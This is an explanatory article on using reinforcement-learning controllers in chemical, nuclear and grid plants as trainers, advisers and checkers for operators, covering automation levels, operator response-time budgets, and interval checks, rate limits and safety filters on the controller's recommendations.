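# Learned controllers as advisers, trainers and checkers for operators of safety-critical plants

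## Learned controllers, operators and the safety layers of a plant

A learned controller is a program that chooses settings for industrial equipment, such as valve opening, pump speed or generator power, using a rule learned from data or simulation rather than written by an engineer. The program is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (RL), in which it tries actions, receives a score for the results, and gradually shifts toward the actions that score well.

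In a chemical works, a nuclear station or a power grid, a wrong setting can wreck equipment or kill people, so engineers have good reason to keep a learned controller from acting alone. It can still help train operators, advise them, check their actions, or carry out an action once they agree to it. Each of these roles has to fit into an arrangement of people and machines that is much older than reinforcement learning.

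### The control room at work

The operator is the person in the control room who watches the plant, answers alarms and changes settings. They work through a distributed control system (DCS), a network of computers spread around the plant and connected to screens in the control room. For example, a flow meter on a pipe sends its reading to a nearby DCS computer, which compares the reading with the set point (the target value for the flow), calculates a correction and sends a signal to a valve. A large refinery can have several thousand such connections. The operator handles few of them directly, and mostly changes set points and leaves the DCS to reach them.

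The correction typically comes from a PID controller, which adds three terms together. If $e$ is the error, set point minus reading, then the signal to the valve is

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}.$$

A PID controller's proportional term responds to the present error, its integral term to accumulated error, and its derivative term to how fast the error is changing. Three constants determine the controller's behaviour, so an engineer can look them up and work out what the valve will do. According to *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025), PID controllers dominate this bottom layer of plant control, but their constants are hard to tune when a process is complex or changes with time.

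Model predictive control (MPC) uses an explicit mathematical model of the plant. At every time step it computes the series of moves that, according to the model, will keep the plant closest to its set points over the next stretch of time without crossing any stated limit. It makes the first move, takes fresh readings and computes again. This works well when the model is good and the computation is quick. Bloor and colleagues' survey lists heavy computation, uncertainty and strongly nonlinear behaviour among MPC's limitations, which RL researchers hope to overcome.

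When a reading passes a preset value, the DCS raises an alarm with a sound, a flashing item on a screen and a short message. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and should come early enough for the operator to make it. Real upsets can cause an alarm flood, which the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines as alarms arriving faster than the operator can effectively manage, for instance more than ten in ten minutes. Before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours.

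For many situations the operator also has a written procedure. The US federal rule *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires employers to write down the steps for start-up, normal running and emergency shutdown, along with the operating limits, the consequences of going outside them and how to return to them. These documents can be clumsy to use during an event. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* describes operators who had to search for the right file by hand, because it wasn't linked to the rest of the system, and then look back and forth between the file and their other screens. Sometimes one operator read the steps aloud while colleagues carried them out.

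Automatic safety devices back up the operator. An interlock is a fixed, independent mechanism that blocks an action or shuts equipment down when a reading reaches a limit. Engineers keep this protection separate from the ordinary control system so that a fault in one does not disable the other. In a pressurised water reactor, when the protection system trips, the control rods fall into the core by gravity. A relief valve, which is simpler, opens above a certain pressure and lets fluid escape to a flare or a vent. Because an automatic shutdown interrupts production, an alarm usually comes first to give the operator a chance to correct the problem.

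Engineers describe these protections as layers: control, then alarm and operator, then interlock, then relief. The operator can formally be a layer. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* covers alarms that a plant counts as protection against a major accident. The safety function consists of the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment the operator then uses, and the response must come from a person. So a learned controller that changes how operators respond to alarms also changes a safety layer, even if it isn't connected to any valve. The interlocks and relief valves still work whatever it recommends, provided nobody lets it bypass them.

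### What reinforcement learning produces

RL treats control as a loop with discrete steps. At each step the controller receives the *state*, a set of numbers that describe the plant, and picks an *action*, such as a new coolant flow. The plant moves to a new state, and the training program computes a *reward*, a single number that measures how good the result was. Training produces the *policy*, the rule that maps states to actions.

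Bloor and colleagues' survey illustrates this with a toy reactor whose state is a temperature and a concentration, each divided into a few coarse levels. If the controller turns up the coolant at medium temperature, the reactor moves to low temperature nine times out of ten; otherwise, a disturbance keeps it at medium. A fixed list of moves would fail because nobody knows in advance which states the reactor will pass through, so the policy needs an action for every state.

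When the job is to hold a plant at its set points while disturbances push it away, a simple reward is minus the sum of the distances from the set points. Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), in *PC-Gym*, a set of simulated chemical processes for testing RL controllers, give this as one of three options. With each distance divided by the working range of its quantity, so that kelvins and metres become comparable, it reads

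$$r_{t+1} = -\sum_i \frac{\left|x_{i,t+1} - x_i^*\right|}{x_{i,\max} - x_{i,\min}},$$

where $x_i$ is a measured quantity and $x_i^*$ its set point.

A hypothetical tank has a temperature set point of 340 K in a range of 300 to 350 K, and a level set point of 1 m in a range of 0 to 2 m. Hot feed is disturbing it. If the controller leaves the feed alone, the next readings are 345 K and 1.2 m, and the reward is −(5/50 + 0.2/2) = −0.20. If it cuts the feed, the readings are 342 K and 0.6 m, and the reward is −(2/50 + 0.4/2) = −0.24. Leaving the feed alone therefore scores better over one step. But suppose the reward at the following step is −0.20 if the controller left the feed alone and −0.05 if it cut the feed. RL maximises the total reward over time, commonly with a discount on later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the two-step totals are −0.38 for leaving the feed alone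 and −0.285 for cutting it, so training favours the cut.

This formula includes no safety limit, so one kelvin adds a penalty of 0.02 whether or not it damages the vessel. The *PC-Gym* experiments show the effect in a simulated reactor that was supposed to stay between 321 and 327 K. A controller trained only to follow its concentration set points had a violation rate of 7.3%. Adding a penalty for leaving the temperature range cut the rate to 0.03%, while an MPC controller with a perfect model had no violations.

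Training itself is a long series of small corrections. The network begins with arbitrary internal numbers, called weights, and acts more or less at random. The training algorithm estimates whether an action turned out better or worse than the policy's usual result from that state, then adjusts the weights to make the better actions more likely. For the *PC-Gym* reactor this took 50,000 steps, which at the simulator's settings comes to about two weeks of continuous running. The trained controllers came close to the perfect-model MPC on that reactor and fell well short of it on a system of four linked water tanks. (The comparison is a hard one, since that MPC also had advance knowledge of every disturbance.)

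### Why an unreadable rule matters more in a plant

The finished policy is a black box. People can see its inputs and outputs, but they cannot read the reasons for an output from its inner workings. An engineer can check the three constants of a PID controller, or the equations and limits inside an MPC. An engineer can also inspect every weight in a neural network, but no particular weight stands for "the cooling pump has failed".

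Testing a learned controller from the outside can partly explain how it behaves. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined an RL controller for industrial compressed air. They changed its inputs and watched the output, and used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to an output. They judged the policy physically plausible. These results are useful evidence about the conditions they tested, but an operator can't know from them what the controller will do in other conditions.

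This hardly matters in a game because, unlike in a plant, a program can lose a million times without harm, the rules stay the same, and the program's input is the exact position on the board.

The states that matter most for safety are rare, so training data may contain few of them or none. *PC-Gym* describes two RL controllers that learned to hold a reactor at 340 K while the temperature of the incoming feed jumped to some value between 330 and 370 K. Within that range the more aggressive controller did better, with an average shortfall against the perfect-model MPC of 77, compared with 139 for the other. At 375 K, five degrees outside the range, it overreacted and caused a large spike in reactor temperature, and its shortfall was 525, compared with 408 for the other. An engineer who had tested only within the training range would therefore have picked the controller that did worse at 375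 K. This is one disturbance in one simulated reactor, so it is little evidence of how often such reversals happen.

Two weeks of trial and error, starting with nearly random actions, would also be unacceptable on a live reactor. Training therefore has to happen mostly in simulation, and any errors in the simulator carry over to the policy. Standard methods also don't guarantee that the policy will respect limits. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes hard constraints as a major remaining challenge in process control. Many methods for constrained RL satisfy limits only on average, so a vessel could still exceed its pressure limit and burst. Bloor and colleagues, in their survey, consider satisfying limits on average insufficient for most engineering systems.

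A policy acts on sensor readings, which can be wrong. If a thermometer sticks at 340 K while the reactor heats up, a controller that relies on it gets no signal to add cooling. The *PC-Gym* benchmarks include slight measurement noise, which is a much milder problem than a failed instrument. An experienced operator may notice that the reading has been suspiciously flat for ten minutes, compare it with another gauge, or send someone to look.

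### What the operator knows, and how hard the work is

That kind of check depends on situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what the plant is doing, why, and what it will do next. The usual definition has three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. For example, an operator perceives that the reactor temperature is 345 K and rising, comprehends that a cooling pump has lost flow, and projects that the interlock will shut the reactor down in four minutes. Advice from a learned controller could help at every level, but it could also let an operator carry out the right steps without finding out what had failed.

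Situation awareness is hard to measure, and how far a result can be trusted depends partly on the method. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 systematic reviews of the methods. The easiest to use is a questionnaire such as the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which people rate their own awareness after the task. Most studies found no significant correlation between SART scores and tests of what people knew. People who did well on the task tend to rate their awareness highly even when it was poor, and the scores may reflect confidence and workload more than awareness.

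The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) tests an operator's knowledge directly. During the task, with the displays still visible, someone asks the operator one question at a time, such as whether a certain pressure is rising. The operator can wait for a free moment to answer, and the researcher records whether the answer was right and how long it took. SPAM detected an expected difference in awareness in 64% of studies, against 85.5% for a rival method that freezes the simulation for questions. In 6 of 15 studies, SPAM's questions harmed performance or added to workload. Because operators can wait to answer, the scores may also miss the moments when awareness was worst. On this evidence, a SPAM result deserves more weight than a SART result, though neither shows much alone.

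Workload is the effort that a task demands of a person, and the standard measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After the task, the operator rates six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, own performance (where a high number means poor), effort and frustration. *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* describes two ways to combine the ratings. The raw score is their plain average. For the weighted score, the operator also picks the item in each of the 15 possible pairs that contributed more to the workload, and each item's weight is the number of times it was picked. Ratings of 80, 10, 70, 40, 60 and 40, in the order above, give a raw score of 50. With weights of 5, 0, 4, 2, 3 and 1, the same ratings give a weighted score of about 65. Two experiments that both report "NASA-TLX" scores may therefore not be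 comparable. The index also measures how loaded people felt, which can differ from how much they had to do.

### Five uses for a learned controller

Abbas and colleagues (2024) interviewed industry experts and operators about where a learned controller could fit into this work, and drew out five uses:

- **Training:** operators learn from the controller how to handle upsets.
- **Advice to the operator:** the controller recommends an action, which the operator may follow or reject (decision support).
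- **Advice to the supervisor:** the recommendation goes to the person who oversees the operator.
- **Validation of actions:** the controller checks what the operator intends to do or has just done, and warns if it looks wrong.
- **Control after confirmation:** the controller asks the operator for permission to carry out an action or a recovery itself (an automation request).

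## Choosing which role to give the controller

Engineers should choose the controller's role separately for each event, such as a loss of cooling water to a reactor, because a controller that helps in one event may be useless in another. They should first ask whether existing control already handles the event. If it doesn't, they should work out whether a person has time to act, whether that person could check a recommendation faster than produce one, and whether the plant could recover from a wrong action. If several roles are suitable, they should choose the one that gives the controller the least authority and still solves the problem.

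There is no established method for choosing the controller's role. In *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, review guidance for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) found that designers had no good way to decide which kind of automation, with how much operator involvement, suits a given application. The order in which designers apply tests to make this choice is therefore a matter of engineering judgement.

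### What each use demands of people

| Use | Who acts on the plant | If the controller is wrong | If it gives no output | Time the person needs | Skill the person must keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The operator, later and alone | The operator learns a bad habit, which may surface months afterwards | The lesson fails; the plant is unaffected | None during the upset | The whole job, including knowing when a lesson doesn't apply |
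| Advice to the operator | The operator | The operator may follow bad advice | The operator falls back on alarms and procedures, perhaps late after waiting | Enough to read, check and act | Diagnosing and choosing an action unaided |
| Advice to the supervisor | The operator, on instruction | Bad advice arrives with a supervisor's authority | The supervisor judges from the usual displays | The same, plus a conversation | The supervisor's own judgement; the operator's readiness to object |
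| Validation of actions | The operator | A false warning delays a good action, or a bad action passes | The operator may take silence for approval | Enough to reconsider before the action takes effect | Choosing the action and checking it |
| Control after confirmation | The controller | A wrong action reaches the plant with a person's approval | The operator has to notice and act by hand | Enough to judge the request and to take over if it goes wrong | Judging a plan and running the plant by hand |

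Missing output is easy to overlook, especially when the controller is a checker. An operator who expects advice can see that none has arrived, but one who relies on a checker can't tell whether an action passed or was never examined unless the screen shows that the check ran.

The skills in the last column also need practice. *Shadow operator* (2023), a paper on training for air-separation plants, argues that operators who supervise algorithms need both awareness and manual skill to step in when a decision is abnormal. Operators get less practice at routine work as a controller takes over more of it.

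### Ten levels and four stages

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed the best-known scale of automation in 1978. Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss (2019), in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations*, reproduce a later version of its ten levels, which in plain terms are:

1. The person decides and does everything without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer cuts the list to a few.
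4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
7. The computer acts, then tells the person.
8. The computer acts and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and itself determines whether to tell the person.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

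Advice to an operator is level 4 on the scale, or level 3 if the controller offers a few options. Advice to a supervisor is rated the same, because the scale covers only one person. Control after confirmation is level 5, or level 6 if the system treats an unanswered request as consent. Training leaves the live plant at level 1. Validation does not fit naturally on the scale, which describes a computer proposing and a person responding, because in validation the operator proposes.

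Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four stages and gave each its own level of automation. In a loss of cooling, *information acquisition* is collecting the temperatures and flows, *information analysis* is working out that a pump has failed, *decision and action selection* is choosing to cut the feed, and *action implementation* is closing the valve. Choi and Kim (2026), in *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors*, explain that this helps because a single scale can't describe a system that analyses data automatically but leaves every action to a person.

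Validation automates the analysis of the operator's own action, but the operator still chooses the action and carries it out. Both kinds of advice automate the selection of an action, and they also automate some analysis if the system names the cause of the upset. Control after confirmation also automates implementation. Training can automate any of these stages in a simulator, but none on the live plant.

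Choi and Kim defined their own six levels for software that guides nuclear operators through procedures. Their third level includes both recommendations and warnings about inconsistent inputs, because the operator still carries out every control action. At the fourth level, the system acts after the operator presses a button, and the operator's role changes from controller to approver. Control after confirmation is the only one of the five uses that makes this change, and Choi and Kim expect it to need more human-factors testing.

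The nuclear industry also has a coarser scale, from O'Hara and colleagues, with five levels: manual operation, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception and autonomous operation. Advice resembles shared operation, and an automation request is operation by consent. In operation by exception, as O'Hara and colleagues define it, the automation does everything until it meets specified circumstances, in which the operator must approve critical decisions. Choi and Kim use "exception" differently, to mean that the system acts unless the operator rejects the action within a set time. If an operator facing a critical decision doesn't answer, the system doesn't act under the first definition but does under the second, so a specification should spell out the behaviour and not rely on the label.

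### How much automation to allow

*An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* (Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues, 2022) describes how designers can use the 2000 model to set the level of automation at each stage. The designer proposes a level, examines how it would affect people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, and adjusts it if the effects are too harmful. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be. Under this model, high automation of decisions is reasonable if operators have time to respond and don't have to take over when the system fails. Plant operators usually do have to take over, which counts against high automation of decisions in plants.

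*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the concern with an experiment in simulated air traffic control. In it, 204 students used software that missed 6 of 30 conflicts between aircraft. For half the students, the software highlighted aircraft converging at the same altitude, and the student decided whether they would come too close. For the other half, the software changed an aircraft's altitude itself. When the software missed a conflict, the students who were used to highlighting resolved it faster. The software never asked permission first in either condition, so the experiment compares something like decision support with automation that goes further than any of the five uses.

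The result fits the lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but people understand the situation less well and recover worse when the automation fails. An earlier meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found this pattern across many experiments.

Researchers disagree about whether the lumberjack effect holds in real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator and reported no such trade-offs. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not properly tested the effect. O'Hara and colleagues had already warned that much of the literature describes students doing fairly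 simple tasks on desktop displays. The lumberjack effect is a good reason for a plant to rehearse controller failures with its own crews, but a weaker reason to rule out a use of the controller in advance.

### What the scales leave out

According to Mackeprang and colleagues, the human-error researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods object that lists of automation levels encourage designers to think they can replace a person at one step of a workflow and leave everything else unchanged. An operator who used to diagnose upsets and now judges recommendations has a different job, may need different displays, and will get less practice at diagnosis.

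A single scale also implies that more automation means less human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate quantities and argues that designers should often aim for plenty of both, according to *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026). For example, two controllers that act after a single confirmation are both at level 5, even if only one of them shows the operator its next three moves and stops at the press of a button.

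Neither scale settles who is to blame when an action goes wrong. At level 5, the operator who approves an action counts as having decided it, even though a black box chose it. If the action damages a vessel, the log will record the operator's approval. Management should therefore agree beforehand who answers for a bad recommendation, a bad approval and a bad refusal. Operators who expect to be blamed only for refusing will tend to approve.

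The scales also assume that the person can refuse. In practice, refusing takes time, some evidence that didn't come from the controller, a workable alternative and a manager who will back the decision. If a request appears 20 seconds before an automatic shutdown and the operator has no other plan, a system nominally at level 5 is in effect close to level 7.

Advice can also become instruction. Niehaus and colleagues analysed a German survey that included about 5,600 people who worked with information technology. Those who more often received instructions from it reported less freedom in how to approach their tasks and more repetitive work. These associations were weak, the survey can't establish cause, and the sample covered many occupations, so this is only a hint about control rooms.

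### Tests that narrow the choice

The comparison with existing control comes first because it can rule out a learned controller. If a well-tuned PID loop or an MPC controller already keeps the plant within its limits, a learned controller adds a black box for little gain. Learned controllers are better suited to jobs that existing control does badly. For example, the Japanese company ENEOS Materials chose a distillation column because its operators had been adjusting the valves by hand.

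Too little time to act can rule out every live use of the learned controller. O'Hara and colleagues hold that people should be in charge of automation and able to redirect or stop it, but that automation should perform some actions because people can't perform them reliably in the time available. Their example is the emergency shutdown of a reactor. A plant should give such a job to an interlock, though the learned controller may still help train operators for what comes afterwards.

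The time available depends partly on the plant's design. Choi and Kim cite SMART, a small Korean reactor whose passive cooling works for 72 hours without operator action. They would rather preserve the operator's authority in emergencies, and they conclude that long grace periods make lower levels of automation tolerable then. They see more value in higher levels during long stretches of routine monitoring, when operators' attention fades.

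The next test is whether the person can check an answer faster than they could produce it. Suppose the controller recommends cutting a tank's feed by 10%. An operator can compare the flows in and out and soon see whether the level will stop rising. But checking a forty-step start-up sequence could mean working through all forty steps. Even looking up values takes time. *ATIM* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which presents a model of how long operators take to act, reports one step in a simulated nuclear control room that took experienced operators 25.5 seconds on average. That step was unusually slow, but ten like it would take more than four minutes.

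The controller is suited to giving advice or handling automation requests when operators can check its answers quickly. If checking an answer takes as long as working it out, the operator must either trust the advice blindly or work out the answer too. Training is a better use in that case, since operators can study the answers between upsets. Validation may also work, because the operator produces the answer and the controller provides a second opinion.

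Reversibility matters most for control after confirmation. An operator can reopen a valve, but can't take a catalyst back out of a batch. A plant might accept automation requests for the valve but have the operator add the catalyst, with a check before the action takes effect. Even for a reversible action, engineers have to consider whether there is enough time for the reversal to work.

### A time budget

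Human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to fail at a task, compares the time a task requires with the time available. Xiao and colleagues note that failure can become much more likely as the time required approaches the time available.

Suppose a fault will push a vessel past a limit in 10 minutes, and the valve that prevents this needs 2 minutes to take effect. The operator must finish setting the valve within

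$$600 - 120 = 480 \text{ seconds}.$$

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) gives an idea of how long people take to respond. It describes an experiment on a simulated formaldehyde plant in which one group had a box of AI suggestions and the other did not. In the first scenario, the mean response time was 339 seconds without advice (standard deviation 150) and 259 seconds with it (standard deviation 170). Both means fit comfortably within the time available, but adding two standard deviations to allow for slow responses gives about 640 and 600 seconds, which are both too long.

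Advice cut the mean response time by 80 seconds but this slow case by only 40, because response times varied more in the group that received advice. Even the improvement in the mean is uncertain, because *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same experiment and found no significant difference in response time in this scenario (p = 0.075). The paper measured response time from the start of the fault to the operator's last adjustment of the valve, so the 10 minutes must also run from the start of the fault, not from the alarm.

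The calculation is only a rough illustration. Two standard deviations above the mean is easy to interpret for a symmetrical bell curve, but response times are typically skewed, with a few very slow cases. *InSight-R* (2025), a study of tasks in a simulated nuclear control room, follows NRC guidance in using a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. If the formaldehyde times followed a lognormal distribution with the means and standard deviations above, about 15% of operators without advice and 9% of those with it would still be adjusting the valve after 480 seconds.

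The assumed spread of response times can change whether a group passes. The guidance that *InSight-R* follows sets the 95th percentile at 1.585 times the median. With the means from the formaldehyde experiment, that gives a 95th percentile of about 515 seconds without advice and 395 with it, so the advised group would pass. With the spread measured in the experiment, the figures are about 620 and 580 seconds, and both groups would fail. Most of the participants were master's students, and experienced operators may well be more consistent. A plant therefore needs response times from its own crews, including the slow ones.

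The time budget also has to allow for correcting a mistake. Suppose an operator with advice sets the valve wrongly at the mean time of 259 seconds. The effect appears at 379 seconds. If the operator corrects the setting a minute later, the correction takes effect at 559 seconds, 41 seconds before the limit. Without advice, the same sequence ends at 639 seconds, which is too late. These figures assume average response times, and a slow operator in either group would have no time for a correction.

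Engineers should therefore use slow cases rather than averages to judge whether a role that depends on a person is fast enough. In this example, advice might still spare the plant some shutdowns, but engineers shouldn't count on it to keep the vessel within its limit. They could fit a faster valve or change the process so that the limit takes longer to reach. To cover the mean plus two standard deviations, the limit would have to be about 12 minutes away with advice and nearly 13 without. Otherwise, the vessel needs an interlock that acts whether or not the operator has finished.

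## Bounding and checking what the controller recommends

Once engineers have chosen a role for the controller, they have to deal with its bad recommendations. A neural network outputs a number for any input, even readings unlike anything in its training, and an operator can't tell from the number alone whether it is sound. One remedy is to check the number against a second, readable model and show it to the operator only if it passes. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues designed such a system for the operators of a simulated formaldehyde plant.

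### A readable model sets the range

The readable model is an influence diagram, a graph of causes, decisions and costs from which a program can compute the action with the best expected outcome. Chance nodes represent things the operator doesn't choose, such as a failed valve or a low flow. Decision nodes hold the available actions, and value nodes hold the costs. An arrow from "nitrogen valve" to "nitrogen flow" means the flow depends on the valve, and an accompanying table gives the probability of each flow for each valve condition. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues built their diagram from physical equations, so an engineer can inspect a link and dispute it.

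When readings arrive, the program works back from them to the probability of each fault. It then computes the expected utility of every action:

$$EU(a \mid e) = \sum_s P(s \mid e)\,U(s,a).$$

Here $e$ is the set of readings, $s$ is a possible fault, $P(s \mid e)$ is the probability of that fault given the readings, and $U(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ if the fault is $s$. The diagram recommends the action with the highest total.

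Suppose the nitrogen flow into a tank reads low. To take invented numbers, there is an 80% chance that the automatic flow control has failed and a 20% chance that only the flow meter has. Switching to manual costs 10 units if the control has failed, and 30 if the meter has, because the operator would then be disturbing a healthy process. Staying in automatic costs 100 units in the first case and nothing in the second. The expected utilities are

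$$0.8(-10) + 0.2(-30) = -14 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8(-100) + 0.2(0) = -80,$$

so the diagram recommends manual mode. It would do so as long as the chance of a control failure stayed above 25%. An engineer who disagrees can point to the probability or cost that looks wrong.

The diagram returns an interval for the flow. Influence diagrams commonly divide a continuous quantity into bands, because their tables have to be finite and narrower bands make the tables larger. The operator needs one number to type in, and the learned controller supplies it.

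### The learned model proposes a number

The second model is a specialised RL agent trained with an algorithm called TD3. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3 for actions that can take any value in a range. TD3 uses an actor network, which turns the plant's state into an action, and two critic networks, which estimate the total reward that will follow from an action. Training pushes the actor toward actions with high estimated reward.

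The critics are sometimes wrong, and an actor that looks for high ratings will find the actions that they overrate. The overrated actions then feed into later estimates, and the error grows. TD3 is designed to slow this down. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The actor picks an action, the program adds a little random noise so that the agent tries new things, and the simulator returns a reward and a new state. The program stores the result.
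2. The program draws a batch of stored results at random.
3. For each result, a slowly changing copy of the actor picks the next action. The program adds a small, capped amount of noise, so that a single freakishly high rating counts for less.
4. Slowly changing copies of both critics rate that next action, and the program keeps the lower rating.
5. The program adds the discounted lower rating to the reward and adjusts both critics toward the sum.
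6. Every second round, the program adjusts the actor and moves the copies slightly toward the current networks.

Steps 4 and 5 set the critics' target to

$$y = r + \gamma \min(Q_1', Q_2').$$

If the reward is −0.20, the discount factor is 0.9, and the two critics' estimates for the next action are −3 and −5, the target is −4.7, based on the lower estimate. Using the higher estimate would have given −2.9.

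The benefit of this caution varies by task. Fujimoto and colleagues removed the step that takes the lower of two estimates from the full algorithm, then retrained it on simulated robots. The average score fell from 4,185 to 850 on a four-legged robot but rose slightly, from 9,533 to 9,793, on another. Using the lower estimate also does not set a safety limit, since both estimates can be much too high, so the trained actor still needs an external check.

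### The algorithm and two worked cases

The combined system repeats these steps while the plant runs:

1. It enters the current readings in the influence diagram.
2. The diagram updates the probability of each fault. If it detects none, the system goes back to step 1.
3. The diagram selects the action with the highest expected utility.
4. If the action needs a setting, the diagram returns an interval from $l$ to $u$.
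5. The RL agent proposes an exact value, $x$.
6. If $l \le x \le u$, the operator sees $x$.
7. Otherwise, the operator sees the interval.

In the published example, the nitrogen flow is low. The diagram recommends manual mode and a flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres per hour. The agent proposes 5.6, which is within that range, so the operator sees 5.6.

If the agent proposes 8, the operator sees only "4 to 7" and has to choose a flow from that range, whose top is 75% higher than its bottom. Showing the range is still better than moving the 8 to the nearest permitted value, 7. That would present the edge of the range as a precise recommendation, when its only support is a proposal that has just failed the check. Engineers should also log each rejection, because the diagram may be wrong rather than the agent.

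### Errors that pass the interval check

The interval gives strong protection against extreme values, such as a proposal of 80, which can't reach the screen. It gives much weaker protection against wrong proposals that look ordinary.

If the diagnosis is wrong, the interval is computed for a fault that the plant doesn't have. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested diagnosis in 20 fault scenarios on a simulated reactor and distillation column. A rule-based program ranked a true fault first in 14 scenarios, and two language models did so in 15 and 18. Many of the mistakes came from confusing faults with similar early symptoms, such as a restricted vent and a biased pressure gauge. All three methods ranked a true fault in their top three in every scenario, so it may be worth also showing operators the second most likely fault and its interval.

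A bad sensor can make both models wrong at once. If the nitrogen meter reads low while the true flow is normal, the diagram infers a shortage and the agent proposes a remedy for one. Their agreement is then no stronger evidence than the one faulty reading. The influence diagram can be used to calculate the value of checking. In the invented example above, an independent gauge that settled which fault was present would let the operator switch to manual only when the control had failed. This would reduce the expected cost from 14 units to 8, so the check would be worth up to 6 units.

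A value within the permitted range can also be harmful. In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios, a drum that collects liquid from the column was leaking, and a language-model agent lowered the drum's level set point but kept it within the range. The lower set point made the control system draw more liquid out of the leaking drum, and the plant shut down at minute 23 of the simulation. Without the agent, it would have lasted until minute 46.

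Building the diagram for a whole plant takes a lot of work. If a quantity depends on five others and each has four bands, its table needs $4^5 = 1{,}024$ rows, and someone has to derive or justify them all. Vyas and Mercangöz's map of the equipment, faults and permitted actions in one reactor and one column, which is a different kind of graph, has 680 nodes and 1,157 links. A refinery would have many such units, and engineers would have to update the graph whenever they changed the equipment.

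People can also make mistakes when they build the checker. Suppose a tank needs 4.6 to 8.0 kilograms of nitrogen an hour, and an engineer uses the gas law to convert this to a volume. At atmospheric pressure and 298 kelvin, the correct range is about 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. If the engineer enters 298 as degrees Celsius, the range becomes 7.7 to 13.4, and the checker would reject an acceptable flow of 5.6 and approve a flow of 8, which is too high. If the engineer instead uses methanol's molecular mass of 32 rather than nitrogen's 28, the range becomes 3.5 to 6.1, which is wrong but plausible enough to escape notice. A readable model makes such mistakes possible to find, but someone still has to review it, preferably someone who didn't build it.

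### Fixed limits

The cheapest alternative is to limit how large a setting may be and how fast it may change:

$$a_{\min} \le a_t \le a_{\max}, \qquad |a_t - a_{t-1}| \le \Delta.$$

If the nitrogen flow is 3 cubic metres an hour and may rise by at most 1 each minute, a move to 8 takes five minutes, which gives the operator time to notice the change and stop it. Checking this limit requires no model of the plant and takes almost no time. *From Detection to Action* (2026), a design for language-model agents that respond to faults, includes a validation step that blocks changes that are too fast. ENEOS Materials put rule-based limits around its distillation controller.

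Fixed limits do not adapt to circumstances. A range wide enough for start-up may be far too loose for normal running, and a tight rate limit delays the correct response to an emergency.

Limits on outcomes are harder to enforce than limits on settings, because the checker has to predict the outcome. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a controller from DeepMind, Google and Trane that did this for the cooling plants of two real facilities. At each decision it sampled 100,000 combinations of settings that respected the fixed limits. A group of neural networks predicted the effects of each combination, and the controller discarded any for which

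$$\mu + \alpha\sigma > u,$$

where $\mu$ is the networks' average prediction for a quantity, $\sigma$ is the spread of their predictions, $u$ is the upper limit, and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. With a limit of 7 °C and $\alpha = 2$, a prediction of 6.5 °C passes if the spread is 0.1 but fails if it is 0.5. If no action was acceptable, control went back to the existing rule-based system, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

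This controller cut energy use by about 9% at one facility and 13% at the other, so the check did not stop it from being useful. But networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions that are all wrong. Luo and colleagues could not guarantee that future readings would stay within limits and accepted small violations, which are tolerable for the temperature of chilled water in a shopping centre but not for the pressure in a reactor.

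### Safety filters

A safety filter also looks ahead, but it can mathematically guarantee safety if its model is right. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into three parts: a monitor that checks whether a proposed action keeps the system safe, a fallback that can always keep it safe, and a rule for intervening.

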